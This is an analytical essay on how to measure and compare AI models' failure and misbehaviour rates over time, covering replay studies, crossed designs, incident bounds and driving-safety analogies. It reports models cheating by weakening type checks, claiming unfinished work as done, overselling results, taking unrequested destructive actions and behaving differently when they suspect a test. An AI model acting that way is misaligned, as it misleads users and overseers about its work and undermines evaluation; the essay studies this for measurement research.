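
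### Two models on one prompt

Giving both models the same prompt removes even the chance differences between their tasks. Under the Rasch model, it also removes difficulty from the calculation. On a task of difficulty b, the odds of success are exp(a_new − b) for the new model and exp(a_old − b) for the old one. If the two results are independent once the difficulty is fixed, then

chance that only the new model succeeds / chance that only the old model succeeds = exp(a_new − b) / exp(a_old − b) = exp(a_new − a_old)

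The b cancels, so the analyst can combine tasks of any difficulty:

gain in ability = ln(tasks only the new model completes / tasks only the old model completes)

For 1,000 tasks from the old mix in the two-model example, the expected counts are:

| | New model succeeds | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old model succeeds | 875 | 30 |
| Old model fails | 82 | 13 |

The estimated gain is ln(82 / 30) = 1.0 logits, with a standard error of √(1/82 + 1/30) = 0.21. On the harder mix, the corresponding counts are 245 and 83, and the estimate is 1.1 logits. The two estimates nearly agree, although the gap between the failure rates is 5.2 percentage points on the original mix and 16.2 on the harder one.

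Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing AI models, uses pairs in a different way. A visitor enters a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before seeing the models' names. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the chance that model A beats model B as

1 / (1 + exp(−(rating of A − rating of B)))

This is the Rasch curve with an opponent in place of a task. But a vote records a preference, even when both answers are correct or both are wrong. Suppose visitors vote for the successful answer when there is only one and otherwise choose at random. The new model would then win 526 of 1,000 votes on the old mix and 581 on the new mix. These results give rating gaps of 0.10 and 0.33 logits, although the true gain in ability is about one logit on both mixes.

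The size of a rating gap therefore depends on which prompts visitors submit. On easy prompts, both models usually succeed, so most voters choose based on something else, such as the style or length of the answer. People may also submit more riddles and test questions to a chatbot comparison site than they would to a chatbot at work.

### Replaying logged prompts

A company can also compare models through replay, which doesn't require experimenting on its users. It draws a random sample of prompts from a usage log and runs both models on each one. A grader then scores the answers in random order, without seeing the models' names. The company can do this before it releases the new model.

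OpenAI has published results for a version of replay it calls deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four successive GPT-5 models. They cut conversations off after a user's message and had the next model in the series write the reply. GPT-5 Thinking then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as claiming to have finished a task without doing so. The study measured misbehaviour rather than task failure, but a grader could score replayed answers for success in the same way.

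OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) found that at least half of these forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the rate in real use. Among the kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least that factor, replay predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that the rate would not change gave a better forecast than replay for 9 of the 20 kinds.

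The largest error in predicting GPT-5.4's behavior was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's users with the same model. Because the tasks and the model matched those in real use, any systematic difference had to come from the replay system. Such differences accounted for most of the largest errors.

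An analyst should therefore run the old model again instead of reusing its logged answers. Otherwise, the comparison also includes any difference between the replay system and the live service.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the same 54,218 Codex tasks, logged from OpenAI's own staff. A monitor for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, flagged 73 of Sol's runs (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%), a reduction of 53%. With so few flags, chance alone means the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 30% to 69%, if the flags are independent.

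Astra was also more likely than Sol to mention in its reasoning that it might be in a test (9.6% of runs compared with 2.8%). The figure was 0.76% in the original traffic. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model mentioned a possible test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Excluding those tasks would not remove cases where a model suspected a test without writing it down.

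Grading can be biased even when the models' names are hidden. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had an OpenAI model judge answers from 15 models made by four companies, without showing it which model wrote each answer. They warn that the judge may still favour OpenAI's models because it and those models follow similar policies. When they used OpenAI's o3 as the judge instead, only 5 of the 105 pairs of models changed order. This makes it less likely that the ranking reflects a quirk of one judge, but both judges could still favour their own company's style.

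A replay grader also has less information than a user. Nobody tries out the replayed answer or complains about it, and the prompt may not fully explain what the user wanted. For code, automatic tests can provide some of the missing information.

### What replay leaves out

When a logged conversation is replayed with a new model, the user's later messages still respond to the old model's replies. If the old model misunderstood a request, the next message may be a correction that the new model would not have needed. Replaying only opening requests avoids this problem, but it ignores how well a model recovers from mistakes. OpenAI found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve its forecasts of misbehaviour, but later turns probably matter more for whether a long job succeeds.

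Replaying an agent's task also requires the environment in which the agent originally worked. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and their results depend on files and services that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the replay is meant to predict.

OpenAI has another language model imitate the tools instead. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 of the company's internal Codex sessions. They gave this model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to some services. A GPT-5.4 judge compared real and simulated sessions and picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra material, it did so 11.6% of the time.

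The original session is less useful to the imitator when the new model takes a very different approach from the old one, so the simulation may be least realistic in those cases.

Old prompts also lack the tasks that users attempt only once they have a better model. Sheahan and Carroll used recent OpenAI models to replay about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The results still gave a rough idea of how often most kinds of misbehaviour occur in ChatGPT today. But forecast errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds most closely connected with agents, which rarely appear in WildChat. In the two-model example, replaying the old prompts would predict a failure rate of 4.3% for the new model, but the company would eventually see 15.8%.

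When users choose tasks they expect the model to complete, their choices can distort even the paired estimate of ability. Suppose the old model's users held back half of the tasks it would have failed. The log then contains only 41 of the 82 tasks that only the new model can do, but all 30 that only the old one can do. The estimated gain drops from 1.0 logits to ln(41 / 30) = 0.3.

### Splitting a change between the model and the tasks

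An analyst learns more by running both models on prompts from both periods. In the two-model example, this crossed replay gives four failure rates:

| | Old period's prompts | New period's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 9.5% | 32% |
| New model | 4.3% | 15.8% |

The usage log contains only the 9.5% and the 15.8%, a rise of 6.3 percentage points. The other two rates make it possible to split that rise into a part from ability and a part from the task mix, but the result depends on which change comes first:

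| Order | Change from ability | Change from task mix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model first, then tasks | −5.2 | +11.5 | +6.3 |
| Tasks first, then model | −16.2 | +22.5 | +6.3 |

The new model prevents 25 failures per 100 hard tasks but only 3 per 100 easy ones, so switching to it prevents more failures if users have already moved to harder tasks. Likewise, the move to harder tasks adds more failures if users still have the old model.

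Averaging the two orders gives −10.7 from ability and +17.0 from the task mix. This average treats the two causes alike, but it is less useful than the result from either order. The −5.2 shows what would have happened if users had kept their old tasks. A company deciding whether to go back to the old model needs the 16.2, because on its current tasks it would have that many more failures per 100 with the old model.

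The paired estimates of ability are 1.0 logits on the old prompts and 1.1 on the new ones, so they hardly depend on the order here. Selection may explain a large difference between the two estimates. If users held back half of the tasks each model would fail, the estimate would fall to 0.3 on the old prompts and rise to about 1.8 on the new ones. A similar gap could arise if the new model had improved more on some kinds of task than on others.

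The order mattered a great deal in a real crossed replay. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked participants to write prompts to make an image generator reproduce a target image. They randomly assigned people to OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or the better DALL-E 3 without saying which, and later ran both groups' prompts on both models. Both groups had the same target images, so the prompts differed in wording but not in the underlying task.

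On average, the DALL-E 3 group's images were closer to the target than the DALL-E 2 group's by 0.0164 on a similarity scale, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. The model's share of this improvement depends on whether the model or the prompts are changed first. Running the DALL-E 2 group's prompts on DALL-E 3 produced a gain of 0.0084, so the model accounts for 51% of the improvement when it is changed first. If the prompts are changed first, the model accounts for 0.0144, or 88%, because the DALL-E 3 group's prompts improved DALL-E 2's images by only 0.0020, which could be chance.

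Replaying only the old prompts would have missed about half of the improvement, because people had written them for a weaker model. Automatically rewriting old prompts may not solve this. In a third group, GPT-4 silently rewrote people's prompts before passing them to DALL-E 3, which removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage. Jahani and colleagues found that the rewriting often added unnecessary details or changed what people had meant.

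In the GPT-5.4 study, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from both its own users and GPT-5.2's, which gives one row of a crossed table. With the model fixed, switching the conversations changed the rate of each kind of misbehaviour by a factor of at most about 2.5. The two models came out only a few months apart, so tasks may change more when a new model is much more capable than the last.

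### When people withhold tasks

Randomisation can't correct for choices people make beforehand. A trial that METR (2026) began in August 2025 had this problem. It measured how long programming tasks take with and without AI rather than how often they fail, but an experiment comparing two AI models could have the same problem.

The trial has data on 57 experienced open-source developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers described each task they planned to do, and METR then randomly allowed or banned AI for that task. In an earlier trial with this design, from the first half of 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In the new trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less for new recruits (15% less to 9% more).

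METR thinks the true time savings are probably larger. In its survey, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Other developers refused to join, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would cut the time by 5% on six of them and by 50% on the other four. The saving over all ten would be 23%. If the developer submits only the first six, even a perfectly randomised trial will measure a saving of 5%, and submitting more tasks of the same kind won't change that.

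Developers withheld the tasks where they expected AI to help most, but such expectations can be wrong. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) tested developers' expectations on the tasks they did submit. AI saved about 12% of the time on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, compared with 5% on the rest and 6% overall. This only weakly supports METR's view, because TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it gave a larger difference. To illustrate how much selection could matter, TFD assumed that half of the sample was missing and had unusually large savings, which put the time saved at roughly 20%.

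The trial also lost tasks after randomisation. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if METR had banned AI for it, and one developer finished none of their no-AI tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the slowest ones, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it is.

METR is considering several new designs:

- **Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay.** Developers may accept a ban on AI more readily if it lasts only a short time.
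- **Fixed tasks.** METR would choose the tasks, so developers couldn't withhold any, but the results might not apply to the work they normally choose.
- **Randomising developers instead of tasks.** Each person would use AI for everything or for nothing. This gives people less reason to withhold particular tasks, but more of them may refuse to take part, and the estimates become less precise.

This problem affects comparisons between two AI models less, because getting the older model is better than getting no AI. But users who know that half of their requests will go to the older model may still take their hardest work elsewhere. In the two-model example, if they withheld all their hard tasks, the trial would show the new model lowering the failure rate from 5% to 2%, but not the much larger drop on hard tasks, from 50% to 25%.

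### Anchor tasks over time

A company can add a fixed set of tasks, called anchor tasks, to its regular traffic and repeat them every month. Because these tasks stay the same, a change in the results must come from the model, the software around it, the grader or chance. Anchors can therefore reveal that a company has changed a model's instructions or tools, even if the model's name stays the same.

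The anchors should look like ordinary requests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each of several conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of replayed ones. Old requests from the log are therefore a good source of anchors, if the company has permission to use them and keeps them out of its training data.

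Anchors also stop being useful for comparing new models once every new model completes them. The company can replace them gradually, as long as each new model and its predecessor run on the same set. Suppose that, at one release, only the new model completes 60 of the anchors and only the old one completes 20. The estimated gain is ln 3 = 1.1 logits, with a standard error of 0.26. After four such releases with a fresh set each time, the total gain is 4.4 logits, with a standard error of 0.52 because the errors accumulate. If the company can still run the first model, it can check the total directly by running the first and newest models on tasks that are neither too easy for the newest nor too hard for the first.

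### The first weeks after a model changes

When a company replaces a model for everyone on the same day, an analyst can compare the failure rate just before the switch with the rate just after it, while most users have not yet moved to harder work. That move took developers using Cursor four to six weeks. The analyst should include only people who were already users before the switch, and the comparison works much better if they can't choose between the two models.

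People may change how they write prompts much sooner than they change their tasks. In the experiment by Jahani and colleagues, participants with DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24% longer on average, even though they had at most 25 minutes. The difference grew over their ten attempts. A comparison over the first few weeks therefore measures both the new model and some of the users' adjustment to it.

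Ordinary variation from week to week is a larger problem. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next. Part of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions between releases. A difference between the week before a switch to a new model and the week after may therefore have little to do with the new model.

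Giving a random half of users the new model first helps separate its effect from changes that would have happened anyway. Suppose the failure rate in that half falls from 9.5% to 5.3%, while in the other half it rises from 9.5% to 10.5% because students are preparing for exams. The new model's effect is then the difference between the two changes, a reduction of 5.2 percentage points. Comparing only the first half before and after the switch would give a reduction of 4.2 points.

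If everyone has already switched, the analyst can still replay prompts from both weeks on the old model. If it fails on 9.5% of the earlier prompts and 12% of the later ones, the tasks have become harder, and the before-and-after comparison understates the improvement.

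## What failure rates show about safety

A failure rate adjusted for difficulty shows how likely a model is to fail on a given task. The harm from using the model also depends on how many tasks people give it, how much damage each failure does and whether anyone catches the failure in time. All of these can change when users move to harder tasks, so adjusting for difficulty can improve the estimate of the model's ability but hide a rise in harm.

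### A flat failure rate with growing harm

Expected harm adds up over the groups of tasks in a log:

expected harm = Σ (number of tasks × failure rate × average harm per failure)

Suppose a company gives a model 1,000 one-hour tasks a month. The model fails on 5% of them, and the company loses as many hours to each failure as a person would have needed for the task. After an upgrade, the company gives 1,000 eight-hour tasks to the new model, which also fails on 5% of them.

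| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each task | 1 hour | 8 hours |
| Failure rate in use | 5% | 5% |
| Failure rate on one-hour tasks | 5% | 1.6% |
| Hours lost per month | 50 | 400 |

The third row uses METR's slope for Opus 4.6, on which an eight-hour task is about 1.2 logits harder than a one-hour task. The new model must therefore be 1.2 logits better, and it would fail on only 1.6% of the old tasks. Despite this improvement, the company now loses eight times as many hours. Bringing the loss back to 50 hours would require a failure rate of about 0.6% on eight-hour tasks, a further improvement of 2.1 logits.

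The company also gives the new model eight times as much work, so its loss per hour of work is unchanged. If it had given the new model only 125 eight-hour tasks, it would still lose 50 hours a month. The eightfold loss may be worth it for a company that bears its own losses and gets far more done. It is worse for outsiders, such as customers whose records a failed job exposes, because they bear more of the harm without sharing the benefit.

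Harm may also grow faster or slower than task length. An early mistake can ruin all the later work that depends on it, while a user who checks the work halfway may lose only half of it. Some short, easy tasks are dangerous, and models occasionally fail at tasks far below their ability.

Severity therefore needs its own rating. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic had Claude rate 998,481 tool calls from its API, each a single action by an AI agent, such as running a command or sending a message. The ratings ran from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how independently the agent seemed to act. Routine system health checks averaged 8.0 for autonomy but only 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Ranking these actions by autonomy would get their order of risk wrong.

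### What a record without incidents can prove

The most serious failures may be so rare that a log contains none. If each session has a chance p of a serious incident and the sessions are independent, the chance of seeing none in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still consistent with the record, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

For 100,000 sessions, the bound is about 3 in 100,000. But it applies to the task mix in the log. If only 200 of those sessions were long tasks, the bounds for the two kinds are very different:

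| | Sessions | Incidents | Upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 99,800 | 0 | 0.003% |
| Long tasks | 200 | 0 | 1.5% |
| All tasks, on the old mix | 100,000 | 0 | 0.003% |

If users move to harder work and a quarter of the next 100,000 sessions are long, the record is consistent with an incident rate of up to 0.37%, or about 370 incidents, even if the model stays the same. This is an upper limit, and the true number could still be zero, but the company can't use the old figure of 3 in 100,000 for the new mix of sessions.

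A record of safe use supports wider use, within limits, when that means more sessions of the same kind. A bound of 3 incidents per 100,000 sessions still allows up to 300 incidents in ten million sessions. When wider use means new kinds of work, such as longer jobs or jobs with access to more systems, how well the record supports it depends on how many similar sessions the log already contains. A company that wanted to bound the rate on long tasks at 1 in 1,000 would need about 3,000 long sessions without an incident.

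An analyst can get a tighter bound by assuming how risk grows with task length. Suppose the short tasks take one hour, the long ones take eight, and the chance of an incident is proportional to length. The log then covers 101,400 hours of work, and the bound for an eight-hour task is about 24 in 100,000 instead of 1,500. Almost all of that precision comes from the assumption, which would be wrong if some incidents can happen only on long tasks, for instance because only those give the model permission to change a live database.

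Less serious events can help test an assumption about how risk grows with session length. If the model tried to delete the wrong file in 0.1% of short sessions and 2% of long ones, risk would seem to grow much faster than length. The analyst would still have to assume that serious incidents follow the same pattern as minor ones.

The simple bound is also too optimistic if sessions resemble each other or people miss incidents. A thousand sessions from one customer with the same setup may provide little more evidence than a few dozen varied ones. Many ordinary failures go unnoticed, and some serious ones may too. If users or monitors notice only half of serious incidents, the bound doubles. The count also starts again when the company releases a new model, unless there is good reason to think the new model is at least as safe on every kind of task.

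Real logs are lopsided in the same way as the example. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, software engineering made up almost half, and every other field at most a few percent. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. If a reviewer checked the whole sample and found no serious harm, the upper bound on the rate of serious harm would be about 3 in a million for all actions, but about 1 in 2,700 for the irreversible ones.

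### Whether misbehaviour grows with difficulty

The Rasch curve describes errors, in which a model tries to do a task and gets it wrong. It doesn't cover misbehaviour, such as cheating on a task, claiming to have finished when it hasn't, or taking actions the user didn't allow. A model could make more errors on harder tasks without misbehaving more, or the reverse, so researchers have to measure the two separately.

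Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether models' errors are systematic or random. They ran the same tasks repeatedly and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error consists of bias, which stays the same from run to run, and variance, which changes. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would have an incoherence near 0, while one that failed differently each time would have an incoherence near 1.

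Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and safety tests. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger models made more coherent errors than smaller ones on easy tasks, but equally or less coherent errors on hard tasks. The researchers conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

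Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it doesn't show how often errors of either kind occur. Suppose total error is 0.10 on easy tasks, of which 0.04 is variance, and 0.30 on hard tasks, of which 0.21 is variance. Incoherence rises from 40% to 70%, but systematic error also grows, from 0.06 to 0.09. The method also needs a clear target, such as a correct answer or a test that code must pass, so it is less informative about open-ended work.

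Whether failures are random or systematic affects what a company can do about them. Running a task several times and combining the answers reduces random errors, but it can't undo an action the first run has already taken, such as sending an email. Systematic failures can be harder to find in a log. If a model always misbehaves in one unusual situation, a log that doesn't include that situation won't show the problem, however long it is.

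An experiment with Qwen3-Coder-30B, a coding model that doesn't reason before it answers, looked at cheating directly. The model had to install an automatic check for type errors in a small program, fix any errors it found and then save its changes. The program already contained 10, 51 or 258 errors. The model could fix them, cheat by bypassing or weakening the check, or give up. It attempted each version 100 times:

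| Errors in the program | Finished honestly | Cheated | Gave up | Gave up without editing anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 25 | 58 | 1 |
| 51 | 0 | 33 | 64 | 50 |
| 258 | 0 | 22 | 76 | 71 |

Cheating did not detectably increase with the number of errors, although the experiment could have missed a change of less than about 19 percentage points. The model gave up more often and much sooner as the number of errors rose. When the instructions for the hardest version offered credit for each error fixed, the model began serious repairs in 41 of 100 runs, compared with 1 of 100 when they offered credit only for a complete fix. It cheated in 12 runs under each set of instructions. So the increase in giving up may have more to do with expected credit than with the model's ability.

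These results look worse to a user who discards abandoned attempts. Among the runs in which the model saved its changes, cheating rose from 25 of 40 to 22 of 22, so that user would conclude that difficulty makes this model cheat. However, the results come from one small model on one task, and the model could not have fixed 258 errors within the limit of 100 steps.

Experience with stronger models on harder work suggests otherwise. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reports that the models he used, mainly Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. On some very hard tasks without a clear automatic test, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time. Newer models have since replaced both.

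Greenblatt says these tasks probably make the problems more common and more visible. They are difficult, hard to check and often run for a long time without a person involved. Greenblatt expects far fewer problems when a user works closely with a model on typical programming.

The post also contains a small example of difficulty adaptation. Greenblatt saw much more cheating from Opus 4.6 than from Opus 4.5, but had started giving the models tasks that invite cheating around the time Opus 4.6 came out. The increase may therefore come from the model, the tasks or both.

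Greenblatt argues that a fixed set of tasks can't show whether this kind of misbehaviour is improving, because it appears mostly near the limit of what a model can do, and that limit rises as models improve. Suppose models misbehave on 10% of tasks whose difficulty equals their ability, and on 2% of tasks two logits easier. A new model that is two logits better would misbehave on only 2% of the tasks that matched the old model's ability. If users then moved to tasks two logits harder, they would see 10% again. The fixed test would correctly show that the new model behaves better on the old tasks, but users would see no improvement in their own work.

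Greenblatt's forecasts account for users giving better models harder tasks, because they concern tasks as hard for future models as present tasks are for present ones. Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that within a year the problems would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be a main obstacle to using the models, and about a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. Greenblatt thought similar problems would very likely persist on work that even experts find very hard to judge.

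### How far the two sides disagree

Some people at AI companies have a more favourable view. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as a document for Anthropic's staff, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned", despite some issues. An AI company employee replied to Greenblatt that current models don't scheme, meaning they don't strategically undermine their training or the people overseeing them. The employee added that models don't deliberately cover up mistakes and generally admit to them when asked directly.

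Part of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Greenblatt doesn't think the models have coherent hostile goals or sabotage work on purpose, and agrees that they usually admit to problems when asked. The employee's list describes deliberate deception, while Greenblatt's complaints are mostly about work that looks better than it is, which a model can produce without deliberately deceiving anyone.

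Different task mixes could explain much of the remaining disagreement about how often a model misbehaves. Imagine that a model misbehaves on 1% of ordinary tasks and 40% of long tasks that are hard to check. If 2% of a user's tasks are long ones, that user will see misbehaviour in about 1.8% of all tasks. If 80% are long ones, the figure will be about 32%. Two such users could disagree about the same model even though both report their experience accurately.

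The task mix probably doesn't explain everything. Greenblatt also suspects that Anthropic has tuned its models to its own tests and that commercial pressure may make its reports too favourable. A programmer in the discussion had never seen Opus 4.6 complete a change to code used in more than about 100 places, or report that it hadn't. Such changes are fairly ordinary software work, though people with bad experiences may be more likely to reply to such a post.

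Two groups that report different failure rates could find out how much the task mix matters by exchanging samples of their tasks, running the same models on all of them and having the same people check the results. If the gap disappeared once each group judged the other's tasks, the task mix would explain it. If the groups still disagreed about the same transcripts, the difference would come from their standards.

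### Users change how they supervise

The harm from a mistake also depends on whether someone stops it. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than new users do, but they also let it act without step-by-step approval more often. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that by 750 sessions, users do this in over 40% of sessions, about twice the share for new users.

Anthropic thinks experienced users interrupt Claude more often because they let it work and step in when needed, while new users approve each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt. More interruptions don't necessarily mean more trouble. In 32% of cases, users interrupted to supply missing context or corrections, and in 17% because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, they interrupted because they already had enough help.

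These figures come from people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day, so the most experienced group is made up of very heavy users. Some of them may have preferred to skip approvals from the start, and the study doesn't separate that preference from changes in each user's habits.

Human involvement is also lower on harder work. Claude estimated that people were involved in 87% of API tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. If these were the only two kinds of task and the complex kind grew from 10% to 50% of tool calls, the share without any human involvement would rise from 15% to 23%, even if nobody changed how they supervised either kind.

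A better model can cause more harm if users catch fewer of its mistakes. Suppose an old model makes a damaging mistake in 10% of sessions and users stop 80% of these in time, so 2% of sessions end in damage. A new model makes damaging mistakes in 5% of sessions, but users stop only 40% of them, so 3% of sessions end in damage. A test of the model alone would find half as many mistakes but would not measure how often users stop them.

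Results can improve even as supervision decreases. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the most challenging tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Claude sorted the sessions into four levels of complexity and judged whether each one succeeded, so the result depends on those judgements. The tasks in the top level may also have changed over the four months. If they got harder, as the evidence on difficulty adaptation suggests, the doubling understates the improvement. The higher success rate also doesn't show whether the remaining failures did more or less damage.

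Users can give a model more independence without waiting for a better one. The longest 0.1% of Claude Code's turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds, so an average would not have shown the change.

Companies can also change supervision for many users at once. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, instead of asking the user to approve each action. In Anthropic's tests, the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. In October, the company announced that it would make auto mode the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several paid plans. Incident rates from before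 and after such a change reflect different supervision as well as different periods.

A safety record should therefore state how people supervised the model. If 60 of the 200 long sessions in the earlier example ran without step-by-step approval, the incident rate for that kind of session could still be as high as about 5%, even though no incidents occurred.

### What driving statistics adjust for

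Traffic safety researchers have long divided crashes by miles driven, and they know some miles are riskier than others. Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers.

To calculate the human figure, Waymo uses police records from the areas where it operates and gives more weight to the places where its cars drive most. This is a form of standardisation, and it matters a great deal:

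| City | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |

Waymo's crash rate is higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but San Francisco is where it achieves the larger reduction in crashes compared with people who drive in the same places. The overall reduction also depends on how Waymo's miles are split among cities. If Waymo had driven half its miles in Phoenix and half in Los Angeles, with each city's crash rates unchanged, the reduction would be 68% instead of 82%.

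Waymo still can't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data don't include it, and crashes are more common late at night. Waymo also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes never reach police records. Without that correction, the human figure would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%, so the broad conclusion doesn't depend on it.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reached a similar result for injuries. It found that over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police.

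The researchers first had to make the two sets of crashes comparable. Self-driving car companies had to report even trivial contacts, and only 22% of the 736 crashes left after initial cleaning were serious enough for a typical driver to report. IIHS couldn't calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage. Reports of AI incidents can't be converted into rates either if nobody publishes how many long or unsupervised sessions took place.

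Road type can explain most of an apparent safety advantage. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road. Between mid-2018 and early 2021, Tesla's figures showed on average 43% fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot than with only its active safety features, such as automatic braking. But *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) points out that freeways, where crashes are rarer, made up 93% of miles with Autopilot and 30% of miles without it.

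Tesla didn't publish crashes by road type, so Goodall used a study of other drivers, who crashed 2.01 times as often per mile off freeways as on them. For the first quarter of 2021, the adjustment works like this:

1. Tesla reported 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot. If r is the rate on freeways, then 0.93r + 0.07 × 2.01r = 23.9, so r is about 22.3.
2. Nationally, 28% of miles in the study were on freeways. On that mix, the Autopilot rate would be 0.28r + 0.72 × 2.01r, or about 38.6.
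3. The same steps raise the rate without Autopilot only slightly, from 48.8 to 49.5.

After the adjustment, Autopilot's advantage in that quarter shrinks from 51% to 22%. The average advantage over all eleven quarters shrinks from 43% to 10%, and in two quarters the adjusted rate is higher with Autopilot than without it.

The remaining 10% would disappear if crashes were 2.3 times as common off freeways as on them, instead of 2.01 times. Goodall's mileage shares come from a small study, mostly in and around Boston, with only 25 Teslas. Drivers also tend to switch Autopilot off before changing lanes or leaving a freeway, when driving is riskier, so even Autopilot's freeway miles may be easier than average. AI users cause the same problem when they hold back tasks they expect a model to fail.

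The comparison group can also change. Tesla later revised the categories in its safety reports, and *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) found that the new crash rate for driving without Autopilot was close to the old rate for cars with neither Autopilot nor active safety features. If those features were active on nearly all miles, the new rate should have been close to the lower rate for cars that used them.

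Adjusted failure rates do not show whether total harm rose or fell. Waymo's figures imply about 180 injury crashes over its 271.3 million miles, and Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 841 more over the same distance. Those 841 crashes were avoided only if people would otherwise have driven those miles. Waymo's crashes on trips that nobody would otherwise have taken by car add to the total. Similarly, a better AI model prevents some failures in work that people already did and adds others in work they would not otherwise have attempted.

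Waymo's record also covers only part of its driving, because its human benchmark leaves out freeways. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, have since calculated separate human crash rates for freeways so that researchers can assess driverless cars there. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to intervene. An 82% reduction in injury crashes on city streets is strong evidence about driving there, but little evidence about how the cars handle freeway roadworks.
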